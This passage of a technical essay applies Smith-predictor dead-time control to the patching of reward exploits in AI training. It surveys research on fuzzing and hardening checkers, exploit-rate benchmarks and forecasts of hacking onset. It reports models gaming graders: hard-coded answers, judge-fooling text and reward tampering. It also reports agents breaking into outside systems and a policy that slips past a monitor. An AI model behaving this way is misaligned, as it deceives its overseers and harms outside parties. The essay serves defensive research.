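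The same filter can instead speed up the original predictor's slow recovery from load disturbances. Da Silva and colleagues used it this way in the comparison described earlier. The slow part of the response disappears if F·H·exp(-s·θ) equals 1 at s = −1/τ. In the running example, F = (0.82s + 1)/(0.3s + 1) meets this condition, and once the corrected water arrives, the deviation fades with a time constant of 0.3 instead of 1. But for a given predictor, faster recovery means less tolerance of dead-time error. This filter amplifies fast signals by a factor of 2.7, and the simple bound on the dead-time error falls from 0.30 to 0.11.

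### Fewer settings to tune

Few plant operators will want to adjust a Smith predictor's five settings by hand. Hägglund (1992), in *A Predictive PI Controller for Processes with Long Dead Times*, reduced the number to three by deriving the model from the controller settings. If the model's time constant equals the integral time Ti and its gain equals 1/Kc, the Smith predictor simplifies to

u(t) = Kc·(e(t) + (1/Ti)·∫ e dt) − (1/Ti)·∫ u(r) dr, with r running from t − θ to t in the last integral

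The first part is an ordinary PI controller. The last term holds the controller back in proportion to the actions it has sent during the most recent dead time. The operator sets the gain, the integral time and the dead time, and can adjust them by trial and error as with a PID controller. Hägglund also recommends the controller for processes with varying dead times. The dead time appears in only one place, so a value calculated from a flow measurement is easy to insert.

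With a gain of 1/k, the simplification makes the closed-loop time constant equal to that of the process, so the loop responds no faster than the process does by itself. This hardly matters on the 100-metre brine line, where the dead time is 50 seconds and the time constant is 20 seconds. The predictive PI controller scores 70 seconds there, or 1.4 dead times, slightly better than a PID controller's 1.5. On the 40-metre line it scores 2 dead times, and PID is clearly better. Hägglund's version becomes more attractive as the dead time grows relative to the time constant.

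### A varying or unknown dead time

A controller with a flow meter can update the modelled dead time as the flow changes. The correct value is the time that the action about to be sent will take to arrive, which depends on the future flow and so differs slightly from the current dead time. Mirkin shows that the reduction method extends to a known varying dead time if the engineer uses this interval. The method also requires actions to arrive in the order the controller sent them, which always happens in a pipe but may not in a communication network.

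If the future dead time is unknown but has an upper limit, the engineer can design for that limit. When measurements come from a network or a laboratory, each can carry a time stamp, and the computer can hold early results until their age reaches the limit. This makes the dead time constant and known, so the predictor's model is correct again, but the loop always runs with the longest delay.

The dead time of water flowing through a pipe can't be read from the water itself, so the engineer has to choose one value for the model and make the loop slow enough to tolerate the rest of the range. If the dead time varies between 0.8 and 1.2, a model set to 1.2 can be wrong by 0.4. Setting the model to 1.0 limits the error to 0.2 and, by the simple bound, allows a loop twice as fast.

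Some loops are stable for every constant dead time. A proportional controller on 1/(s + 1) achieves this if its gain is at most 1, but it leaves at least half of every set-point change uncorrected. Wafi gives a general condition for such stability when a neural network acts directly on the delayed state, without a predictor. The condition is conservative and applies only to processes that are stable without control.

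Checking that the loop is stable for every constant dead time in a range doesn't prove that it is stable when the dead time varies within that range. Mirkin points out that a constant delay leaves the total energy of a signal unchanged, but a varying one can increase it. While the delay is growing, it can output the same past value several times in a row. A simulation should therefore include changes in dead time at least as fast as those the plant will produce.

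The remaining option is to estimate the dead time while the process runs. Wafi's method for fitting the dead time to a record, introduced earlier, uses the measurement y and the model's output ŷ to calculate

J′ = ∫ (y − ŷ)·(dŷ/dt) dt

J′ is the rate at which half the accumulated squared error changes as the modelled dead time increases. If the model output ŷ rises before the measured output y, then y − ŷ is negative while dŷ/dt is positive, so J′ is negative and the method lengthens the modelled dead time. It repeats this step until J′ is close to zero, keeping the estimate within a range the engineer considers physically possible.

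The inputs have to vary because, when the output is flat, dŷ/dt in the formula is zero and every dead time fits equally well. A good controller keeps the output flat, so the engineer may have to disturb the process to get a usable estimate. The method can also settle on a wrong value if the recorded signal is periodic, because a dead time that is off by one full period fits as well as the right one. Wafi therefore proves convergence only for a fixed record and a starting value near the true dead time.

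Even if the dead-time estimate converges, the loop may not be stable while it adapts. In a running loop, each new estimate changes the feedback signal, which moves the valve and so changes the data for the next estimate. The estimate can also pass through values that make the loop oscillate before it reaches the right one. Wafi says that the result doesn't cover an online estimator and didn't use the estimator in the simulations. A cautious engineer would update the dead time slowly and keep it within a range narrow enough that the loop is stable for any combination of real and modelled values in that range. Each fixed value is then safe, but this doesn't prove that the loop stays stable while the value changes.

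### Model predictive control

Model predictive control goes further than any of these variants. At every sample, the computer uses a model to simulate many possible sequences of future valve movements, chooses the one with the best predicted result, and carries out its first movement. Because the model includes the dead time, the compensation is built in, as Festl and Stolz remark. The method is worth using when valves reach their limits or when several valves affect several measurements at once, because the computer can account for these conditions when it chooses a sequence. It needs a model of the whole plant and enough computing time at every sample, which is why Festl and Stolz looked for something faster for a moving car. For a single loop that stays within its valve limits, it offers little advantage over a filtered predictor.

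The table lists each fault with the variant that addresses it and what that variant costs.

| Fault | Variant | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constant load leaves an offset on an integrating process | Load estimator, or a separate controller for the surprise | Extra settings and more sensitivity to noise |
| Deviations grow by themselves | State predictor, with an observer if sensors measure only part of the state | Errors in the measured state grow by exp(A·θ) |
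| The effect of an action depends on a vehicle's heading | Simulated movement rotated to the real heading | A vehicle model that is accurate over one dead time |
| The model is uncertain | Low-pass filter on the surprise | Disturbance scores rise by k·τf for a load step |
| Recovery from load disturbances is slow | Filter that cancels the slow part of the response | Less tolerance of dead-time errors, more noise at the valve |
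| The predictor has too many settings | Hägglund's predictive PI | A loop no faster than the process itself |
| The dead time varies and the controller can measure it | Model with an updated dead time | A flow meter or similar sensor, and some knowledge of the future flow |
| The dead time varies within known limits | Design for the upper limit or the whole range | A slower loop at all times |
| The dead time is constant but unknown | Identification from recorded data | Deliberate disturbances, and no proof of stability while adapting |
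| Valves reach their limits or affect several measurements | Model predictive control | A model of the whole plant and more computation |

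## Whether anticipating reward exploits works like a Smith predictor

A team that patches reward exploits works from late reports, much like the controller on the brine line. Reviewers may learn this week how often a model gamed its score three weeks ago, by which time the team may have changed the scoring. Some teams also try to anticipate exploits by attacking their own scoring before training starts, or by forecasting how often a model will exploit it. Whether this amounts to a Smith predictor depends on how they use the forecast once the late reports arrive.

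A comparison between AI training and the Smith predictor should name a counterpart for each part of Smith's scheme, as Miall, Weir and colleagues (1993) did for the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. In *Is the cerebellum a Smith predictor?*, they suggested that the cerebellum holds two internal models. One predicts the result of a movement before the senses report it. The other delays a copy of that prediction until the sensory feedback arrives, so that the brain can compare the two.

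The nearest published argument for AI is in the position paper *Out of Control*, where Perrier (2025) urges researchers to use formal control theory to make AI systems do what people intend. He treats a training run as a process whose state is the model's weights and whose control action is the update at each step. But in his worked example, the measured safety score depends on the present weights, so there is no dead time to compensate for. The comparison with Smith's scheme therefore has to be based on the definition of a Smith predictor rather than on experiments.

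### Mapping the parts

| Part of the control loop | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|
| Set point | A reward that pays an exploit no more than it is worth |
| Process | Everything from a patch to the reports: the reward, the training run and the review |
| Control action | A patch |
| Dead time | The interval after a patch during which the reports show no effect of it |
| Measurement | The overpayment or exploit rate that reviewers find in past attempts |
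| Disturbance | A new exploit, or a change in the tasks that makes an old one pay more |
| Primary controller | The rule that decides how large a patch a given error deserves |
| Model | A forecast of the present error that takes account of earlier patches |

The correction delay starts when an exploit appears and includes one review, then one repair. The dead time starts when the team decides to patch and includes one repair, then one review. If the review time and the repair time never vary, the two delays are equally long, and a team could use its usual correction delay as the dead time in its model. If reviewers overlook an exploit for months, its correction delay is much longer, but the dead time of the patch that follows is no longer than usual.

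The time constant also has a counterpart. A patch can immediately stop an exploit from earning reward, but the model needs some further training before the behaviour becomes rare.

### What a practice has to do to count as a Smith predictor

Translated into patches, the feedback signal of a Smith predictor (the measurement minus the delayed model output plus the undelayed one) sets three requirements:

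1. The team forecasts the present state, which no report shows yet.
2. The forecast counts the patches already made whose effects the reports do not show yet.
3. When a report arrives, the team compares it with the forecast for the period the report describes, and only the difference prompts more correction.

A forecast can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Extending the trend of recent reports gives an estimate of the present, but the trend does not reflect a patch made yesterday. Derivative action has the same weakness on a process with long dead time.

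Comparing the forecast with late reports keeps it from drifting from reality, which MathWorks gives as one purpose of the comparison. If a report shows exactly the overpayment the team expected for that period, the team already has the matching patches in place and should carry on as planned, even if the number looks alarming.

A list of patches with their dates and expected effects would be enough for this, without a computer simulation, as long as the team writes down its forecasts and checks them.

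### Red-teaming is feedforward

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Suppose a red team discovers that a coding score gives credit for hard-coded answers, and the developers fix the score before training begins. They have removed a disturbance before it had any effect, which control engineers call feedforward. Similarly, a second sensor upstream on the brine line could detect saltier water so the controller can close the valve early.

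Unlike a Smith predictor, feedforward can prevent the error altogether. It also can't produce the growing swings of a delayed feedback loop, because the result of one correction doesn't influence the next. But for the same reason, it can't correct a patch that turns out to be too weak.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that organisations track what red teams find, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fixes cause no new problems. It also warns that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every issue. A team that waits for the result of each check before acting again is using ordinary feedback. To work like a Smith predictor, it would also have to forecast what each check will show.

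### A rate forecast is half a predictor

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses records of other training runs to forecast when an exploit will become dominant in a run that hasn't started. The forecast uses no measurements from the run after training begins, so in control terms it is a model running without a sensor. It could account for a patch if someone included the patch in the simulation, but it wouldn't show whether the patch worked less well than expected.

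Williams, Sheahan and colleagues come closer in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. After a model's release, they compare their forecasts with the measured rates, which is the same subtraction a Smith predictor makes. However, they use the difference to grade the forecasting method rather than to drive a running series of patches.

Williams and colleagues also mention that changes to the model's instructions and other adjustments during deployment complicate their analysis of misbehaviour rates over time. A Smith predictor would include those adjustments in its forecast as control actions.

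### Correction in a running loop

Some researchers build correction into the training run. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that existing defences typically either require developers to know the flaw in advance or repair the reward once without monitoring it afterwards. It proposes auditing the reward throughout training instead. This shortens the feedback delay, like moving the salinity sensor closer to the valve.

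*HarnessRL* (2026) describes the running loop that comes closest to a Smith predictor. One part of the system proposes changes to the choice of tasks, the guidance given to the model, or the rubric (the criteria for scoring its answers). Another part measures each change's effect on a frozen copy of the current model and accepts the change only if the effect is suitable. It sends rejected proposals back with their measurements, so the next proposal can take them into account.

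This mostly avoids the need for prediction by measuring sooner. Control engineers likewise advise shortening the dead time before trying to compensate for it. But a frozen copy shows only how the current model performs under the new rubric. The effect of training on that rubric for another thousand steps still appears only after a delay.

A full Smith predictor would also forecast that later effect. The team would record the exploit rate it expected after each change and treat the change as pending until the reports covered it. If the measured rate was then higher than the forecast for the same period, the team would correct for the difference and revise its estimate of how well such changes work.

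### A worked example

Suppose a coding score gives a shortcut 40 units more than it should. In each training round, the team can adjust a penalty on the shortcut, and the change takes effect in the next round. The reviewers' reports are three rounds old. Each time, the team adjusts the penalty to remove half of the error it believes exists.

If the team relies on the latest report, it sees an error of 40 in each of the first four rounds and removes 20 units each time. The actual error is gone after two patches, but the team applies two more. The penalty is then so high that legitimate programs resembling the shortcut lose reward they should receive. The table shows this as a negative error.

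| Round | Latest report believed | Pending patches subtracted | Patches only 60% effective | Delay taken as 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| 3 | −20 | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| 4 | −40 | 2.5 | 17.5 | −7.5 |
| 5 | −50 | 1.25 | 14.4 | −8.8 |

The swings in the first column keep growing. The error climbs back to 60 in round 12, then falls to about −71 in round 19. The swings grow whenever the team removes more than about 45% of the reported error per round. Removing only a tenth avoids the swings, but the error then takes nine rounds to fall to 10.

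The second column shows what happens when the team keeps a list of pending patches. In round 1, the report still shows 40, but the team has already removed 20 units that the report doesn't cover, so the team estimates the error at 20 and removes 10. In round 2, it subtracts both patches and gets 40 − 30 = 10. The error falls by half in every round, just as it would if the reports were immediate. When the report on round 1 arrives in round 4, it shows the expected 20, so there is no difference to correct.

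### When the forecast is wrong

In the third column, each patch removes only 60% of what the team intended. The team can't know this for four rounds. By round 3 it believes the error has fallen to 5, while the real figure is 19. The report that arrives in round 4 shows 28 instead of the expected 20, so the team adds the difference of 8 to its estimate. It then makes a patch of 5.25 units instead of 1.25. The error eventually falls by about 16% per round, much more slowly than planned.

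Patches that are too strong are more dangerous, but this loop stays stable until they are about 2.4 times as effective as the team assumed.

In the last column, the patches work as intended, but the team believes its reports are two rounds old when they are three. It therefore stops counting each patch as pending one round too early. In round 3 it still has a report of 40, but it subtracts only 15 units of pending patches instead of 35. It estimates the error at 25 and applies a patch of 12.5 units when the real error is 5, so the error overshoots to −7.5. The error reaches −9.7 in round 7 before it dies away.

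If the team assumes a delay of four rounds, it makes the opposite mistake. It subtracts the effect of a patch that the report already reflects. In round 4 it therefore concludes that honest work is rewarded too little and loosens the penalty, which raises the error from 2.5 to 11.25.

### New overpayment in every round

If the tasks keep changing and add 2 units of overpayment per round, the error would settle at 4 with immediate reports, because half of 4 is enough to cancel the new overpayment. With reports three rounds old and a correct list of pending patches, it settles at 10. The team sees 10 in the report, subtracts three patches of 2 units each and believes the error is 4. This estimate leaves out the 6 units of overpayment that have appeared since the round the report covers. The storage tank in the rain had the same kind of permanent offset, and the remedy is the same. The team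 has to estimate how fast new overpayment arrives and include it in the forecast.

Under this steady load, the final error depends on the delay the team assumes, even if the real delay stays at three rounds. The error settles at 8 if the team assumes two rounds and at 12 if it assumes four. Companies that reorder stock face a similar problem. In *Eliminating inventory drift in supply chains*, Disney and Towill (2005) study an ordering policy that counts goods still on their way, and point out that the policy requires an estimate of the delivery time.

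### Patches that do not add up

The example assumes that patches add up. Penalties do, as do changes in the weight of a scoring criterion or in the share of corrective examples in the training data, but many other patches don't. If the team relies on an old report and adds the same hidden test twice, the second copy has no effect, because it catches only the hard-coded answers that the first already catches.

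For patches of this kind, a list of pending changes saves duplicate work, but there is no oscillation for it to prevent. If the team responds to each old report by making the test stricter, however, it may overcorrect and reject legitimate programs. An equivalent of the Smith predictor is therefore useful mainly where developers adjust something by degrees.

Prediction also can't help a team that has no time to act on it, just as it can't help a controller whose valve has reached its limit. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic post for reports that exploits and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. In the worked example, if 2 units of overpayment appear in every round and the team can remove only 1, the error grows by 1 unit per round even with a perfect forecast.

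### Exploits that grow between reports

The excess reward in the example stays constant until someone changes the reward function, but the exploit rate can grow without any such change. Deng and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can find an exploit that is rare at first and rapidly amplify it. A team trying to control the exploit rate therefore faces an open-loop unstable process, at least until the exploit appears in most attempts.

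The team therefore needs the equivalent of a state predictor, one that restarts its forecast from each new report. Suppose the exploit rate grows by 20% per round when nobody intervenes. If a report from three rounds ago gave a rate of 10%, the rate now is about 17%, before the team subtracts the effect of its pending patches. Any error in the reported rate also grows by a factor of 1.7, so a small sample of reviewed attempts becomes a bigger problem as reports get older.

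### Exploits of an unforeseen kind

The predictor on the brine line can still respond to a new disturbance, because the sensor measures extra salt whatever its source. Reviewers, however, may miss an unfamiliar kind of exploit. If they count only the exploits they recognise, their count can match the forecast while the model gets its reward in some other way, leaving no difference to prompt a correction.

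*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that this problem will get worse. Longer and more complex tasks allow many more behaviours, so developers can't realistically patch every exploit, and training searches those behaviours with increasing power. The essay compares patching by hand to plugging leaks in a container under rising pressure, and predicts that people will eventually fail to keep up. It attributes the difficulty to missing information, since nobody can list in advance every case in which a high score would be undeserved.

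The essay does expect patching to work well in the short term. Some surprises are also easier to recognise than to predict. The essay discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the essay, an AI judge that knew OpenAI's rules for its models would have recognised this as wrong, but there was apparently almost no monitoring. A broad measurement could have detected the behaviour even if nobody had anticipated it.

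*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a measurement of this kind. During training, one AI verifier scores the model's answers against a rubric. A panel of three stronger AI judges then evaluates the trained model. It counts as exploitation when the verifier is more favourable than the panel, so nobody has to know the trick in advance.

The panel can still miss problems that the rubric doesn't cover. Even when the researchers trained with a stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original one. A team that compared its forecasts only with rubric scores would have seen no reason to correct anything.

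### A policy that responds to the patch

Moving the valve doesn't change the pipe on the brine line, but a patch changes which behaviours are rewarded, and training then moves the policy (the model under training) towards other behaviours. Suppose one shortcut earns 40 units of excess reward and a second earns 30. Closing the first reduces the largest available excess by only 10 units, so a patch that the team expected to be fully effective is 25% effective. If the reports cover both shortcuts, the team will notice the shortfall, as it did with the patches that were 60% effective. But at 25%, the error in the worked example eventually falls by only about 5% per round.

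In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 72 simulated settings based on rules and regulations in areas such as finance and healthcare, and rewarded plans that scored well under the rules. After each training iteration, they wrote a patch for every successful loophole and added it to the rules. Plans that broke a patch earned nothing. The process didn't settle, because each patch redirected the search towards subtler loopholes.

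Late reports can't explain this result, because the patches arrived after a single iteration, so compensating for dead time would have made almost no difference. However, the experiment may overstate the problem for ordinary training, because the model could read the patches, and the reward gave extra credit to plans that beat the best score so far, which encouraged a continual search for new loopholes.

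A patch can also damage the measurement. In a toy example from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the reward function gives too much reward for emphatic words, and a monitor detects all of them except "indeed". Penalising the detected words produces a policy that consistently uses "indeed". The reports would show a completely successful patch while the policy still received the excess reward. This is worse than a weak patch because comparing the forecast with the report would not reveal the problem.

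These findings don't rule out a model that includes the policy's response. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) simulated a patch in each of four training runs by using a rule to reject one known exploit. Before each run, they predicted which remaining exploit would appear first, based on how often the policy produced each one and how often the AI judge accepted it. They were right in three of the four runs, which is a small sample. The researchers had also planted the possible exploits themselves, so the test doesn't show whether this method can predict unforeseen kinds.

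The same measurements were poor predictors of what happened later in training. In several runs, a second exploit appeared after the first and sometimes replaced it, although the second exploit's initial measurements hadn't suggested this would happen. Once the first exploit dominated, only an exploit that the judge accepted more often could gain on it. A forecast made from the starting policy therefore becomes outdated as training proceeds. To keep the forecast useful, a team would have to measure the current policy again after each patch and compare the result with the prediction.

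## Anticipating exploits before a training run

Before a training run starts, a team can attack its own scoring, fix the exploits it finds and attack again, often within a day, because it doesn't have to wait for delayed reports. But these attacks don't show how training will change the model's behaviour, so a team that can't remove every exploit also needs to forecast when the remaining ones will dominate that behaviour.

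### Searching for exploits

The simplest search, which software engineers call fuzzing, feeds wrong answers to the checker (the program that assigns the reward) and records which ones it accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, software commands and short programs, then generated wrong answers likely to fool them. The faulty checkers accepted between 56% and 87% of the wrong answers, while stricter versions accepted none. Because Ray built in the faults, these percentages are weak evidence about real checkers. An existing open-source checker for mathematics accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but didn't present it as the final answer in the required way, so a more lenient team might count them as correct.

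Ray also had a simple program search for answers that earned a high reward. The program reached an average reward of 0.97 with the faulty arithmetic checker, although a strict checker passed only 15% of its answers. In a separate test, a search through a fixed set of answer templates found an exploit within four tries in all 100 trials. A training run that samples hundreds of attempts per step would find an exploit that common almost immediately.

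For longer tasks, researchers use AI agents to search for exploits. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to earn full marks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the checkers, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Many of these had several unrelated exploits, so closing one left the others open.

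*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, puts the figure at 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both papers report exactly 3,632 successful exploits, so the higher share probably comes from counting tasks differently rather than from a new search. For one benchmark, Terminal Bench 2.0, the share rises from 15% to 53%. Both counts cover only exploits that these attackers found.

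A search like this produces a list of exploits but doesn't show how often a model would use them in training, because the researchers told the attackers to cheat. A model that is trying to solve the task may never find an exploit that a determined attacker finds in minutes. Or it may find the exploit by accident early in the run, earn full reward and repeat it from then on.

### Repairing what the search finds

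Hardening means changing a checker or an environment so that exploits no longer earn reward. Zhong and colleagues automated this with three AI agents. One attacks the checker, a second patches it, and a third attempts the task honestly to make sure the patched checker still accepts real solutions. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or it reaches the round limit.

The results depended heavily on the tasks. On KernelBench, where the task is to write faster programs for graphics processors, the success rate of previously published exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, their success rate fell only from 50% to 39%, although the rate for new attacks by a stronger model fell from 39% to 17%. The KernelBench tasks share a single checker, so a fix for one task can protect all of them, whereas the Terminal Bench tasks vary much more.

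Hardening also made the checkers reject more honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by testing patches against one reference solution instead of an agent. The patches blocked a standard programming method that the reference solution didn't use, and the final checker rejected every honest attempt until the researchers had two of the defences relaxed.

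Zeng and colleagues added stronger safeguards. Their checker runs in a separate environment and receives only the files it needs to score. Each patch to the checker has to pass a review, and the patched checker must still accept a collection of known honest solutions and a new honest attempt. The attacker can read the checker's code, which helps a weak model find faults that a stronger model might find without seeing the code.

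They also measured what the search had missed. Weaker OpenAI models did the attacking and repairing, and stronger models then attacked the result. The table shows the share of tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 exploited at least once in three attempts.

| Task collection | Tasks | Before hardening | After hardening | After hardening, with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 102 | 87% | 18% | 72% |
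| KernelBench | 53 | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| SETA | 155 | 99% | 50% | 86% |

Opus 5 could exploit 295 of these tasks before hardening. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them, leaving 94 with an exploit that the weaker models had missed or failed to close. About four fifths of the 94 were in SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. This is the least encouraging result for AI training, because a team that generates its training tasks automatically is likely to face similar tasks.

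Three failed attempts don't show that a task is safe, either. The last column suggests that most of the hardened checkers still had faults that Opus 5 could find once it had the code. A model in training normally can't read the code, but it may get thousands of attempts instead of three.

More rounds of hardening helped less and less. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5 succeeded in 70% of individual attempts without the code before hardening. Moving the checker to a separate environment reduced this to 30%, two rounds of repair to 18%, five rounds to 13% and fifteen rounds to 12%. With the code, its success rate was 63% after fifteen rounds and still falling. Collecting up to 15 attacks and repairing everything at once left the success rate with the code at 73% or higher, because the attacker never got to test the repaired checker.

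Hardening on this scale caused few additional honest attempts to fail. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts by Opus 5 that passed fell from 93% to 91%, but it fell to 71% when the researchers left out the safeguards. They did not train a model on the hardened tasks, so the experiment shows that the exploits became harder to find on purpose, but not that a model would stop finding them during training.

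Training can also turn up an exploit that the designers had not thought of. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports a case from its designers' own reinforcement-learning experiments, in which an agent learned to submit increasingly complicated text until the AI judge approved wrong results. Through ordinary feedback, the researchers found the exploit and stopped it by adding a general check on the style of the answers.

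A team can count missed exploits exactly only if it knows where they are. The tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) contain planted exploits, and a program flags every use of them, so the count doesn't depend on an AI judge. A team could run its own search on such tasks and measure the share of planted exploits it finds. The search may find a smaller share of real exploits, since nobody designed those to be recognisable.

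### Exploit rates without instructions to cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models use exploits when nobody asks them to. The tasks cover data processing, computer log searches, program speed and the reconstruction of damaged records. Each task has six steps and an honest solution. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. Fixed rules check the record of each run for signs of an exploit, such as reading files meant for the grader or inventing the result of a skipped step.

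The 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Their exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. By the stated design, each model has about 275 scored results, so a single exploit changes a rate by almost 0.4 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The rates are also lower bounds, because the rules can miss unfamiliar exploits.

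Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and their initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples in its later training, used exploits in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. Thaman notes that the two models also differ in other ways, but the gap appears in all four groups of tasks. A rate measured before reinforcement learning may therefore be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

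Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same available exploits. Every model's exploit rate rose, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When a model had to complete several steps in sequence, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first one the model couldn't check itself. A team that measures exploit rates on easy tasks and trains on hard ones will probably underestimate the rate during training.

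Thaman then hardened the environments, mainly by protecting the scoring files, hiding information the model didn't need and checking each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of successful tasks barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This is a larger relative reduction than the automated searches achieved on most tasks, perhaps because a model that cheats only when the shortcut is obvious stops once it is removed. Thaman expects smaller gains from hardening as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

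### When exploits arrive faster than repairs

Unlike a research benchmark, which stays the same while someone repairs it, a company's set of environments keeps growing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that an automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, but by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than the system could vet them. A person had to judge each environment the system flagged, and exploits and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

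In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for exploits, broken tasks or misconfigurations. The share with exploits was therefore lower, but Anthropic doesn't report that share, the repair times, or the number of exploits waiting for a fix. The post is good evidence that a large developer fell behind, but it doesn't show how far.

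In some cases the automated system correctly flagged an environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the flawed environment stayed in training longer. Better detection alone would not have solved the problem, because the correction delay also includes the time it takes to convince someone that an exploit is real.

When Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February, it also discarded the last three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. The brine line has no such remedy, because a controller can't take back water that is already too salty. Going back to an earlier copy loses the computing time used since it was saved, and works only if the team recognises the problem and still has a copy from before the problem began.

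To find out what happens without such precautions, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments with known exploits. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward to get a higher score. Missed exploits can therefore affect a model's behavior well beyond the tasks that contain them.

Tests before a model's release can miss such behaviour too. Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems in four incidents during security exercises. In a later assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested an exercise that both gave conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

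### How SimHack simulates a training run

SimHack, the forecasting method mentioned earlier, assumes that some exploits will remain. It forecasts the hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts use the exploit. The forecast is for a particular recipe, meaning a starting model, prompts in a particular order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per prompt.

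SimHack doesn't simulate the model's billions of weights. For each prompt, it keeps track of just three probabilities, for a correct attempt, an exploit and anything else. A forecast takes five steps:

1. The starting model attempts every prompt many times, 1,024 times in the main experiment. The shares of correct, exploiting and other attempts become that prompt's starting probabilities.
2. The simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next training step and draws random attempts from their probabilities. A typical step has 16 prompts with 16 attempts each.
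3. It scores each attempt relative to the others on the same prompt, as the real training algorithm does.
4. An update rule turns these scores into new probabilities for every prompt, including those not in the batch.
5. The simulator repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run and notes the onset. It then starts again from the original probabilities. After 100 simulated runs, the onsets form a distribution.

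The relative score in step 3 is

a = (q − μ)/σ

where q is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. The update rule changes an offset, Δ, for correct attempts and another for exploits. Both start at zero. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes, each step calculates

new Δ = Δ + ρ·(A·Δ + b)

where ρ follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the existing tendency, and b adds a new push. The simulator calculates both from the scores in the batch. To do so, it uses two short lists of fitted numbers for each prompt and type of behaviour. They describe how strongly results on that prompt affect other prompts and how strongly the prompt responds to results elsewhere.

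The simulator multiplies the starting probabilities of correct attempts and exploits by exp(Δ), using each one's own offset Δ, leaves "other" unchanged, and then rescales all three to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt starts with 30% correct attempts, 1% exploits and 69% other. If only the exploit's offset rises, an offset of 3 brings exploits to 17%, and an offset of 5 brings them to 60%. A steady increase in the offset can therefore leave an exploit rare for a long time and then make it dominant quite suddenly.

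Deng and colleagues fit the numbers to a few real training runs, called reference runs. At each step of those runs, the rule predicts the share of each behaviour, and the fitting procedure adjusts the numbers to make the observed shares as likely as possible. The rule then stays fixed, and the simulator can apply it to recipes that nobody has run.

### Why the starting rate doesn't settle the onset

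How often the starting model uses the exploit is not a reliable guide to when onset will occur, though it would be much simpler to measure. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a model with a higher starting rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset.

The relative score explains part of this. In the experiments, an exploit and a correct solution earn the same reward. If one of 16 attempts uses the exploit and the other 15 fail, the exploit has a relative score of about 3.9. If eight of the other attempts solve the problem correctly, the exploit's score is only about 0.9, because a high reward is no longer unusual. The exploit is therefore reinforced more than four times as strongly on a prompt the model can't solve as on one it solves in half its attempts.

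The order of the prompts matters for a similar reason. A recipe that began with easy prompts reached onset earlier than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this was because it left the difficult prompts for later, when few correct solutions remained to compete with the exploit.

Chance also matters, because training can reinforce an exploit only after an attempt has used it. If an exploit appears once in 1,000 attempts at a prompt, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including it, and a batch of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per prompt can make the onset earlier. Two runs of the same recipe can also differ widely, depending on when the exploit first appears.

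A rare form of an exploit can spread more than a common one. In one environment, the model could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. At first, wrong programs that happened to pass these examples were fairly common, while programs that hard-coded the example answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs eventually dominated. The prompts that the fitted rule ranked as most likely to spread exploits to other prompts also produced hard-coded answers or similar shortcuts. A team could inspect such prompts before training.

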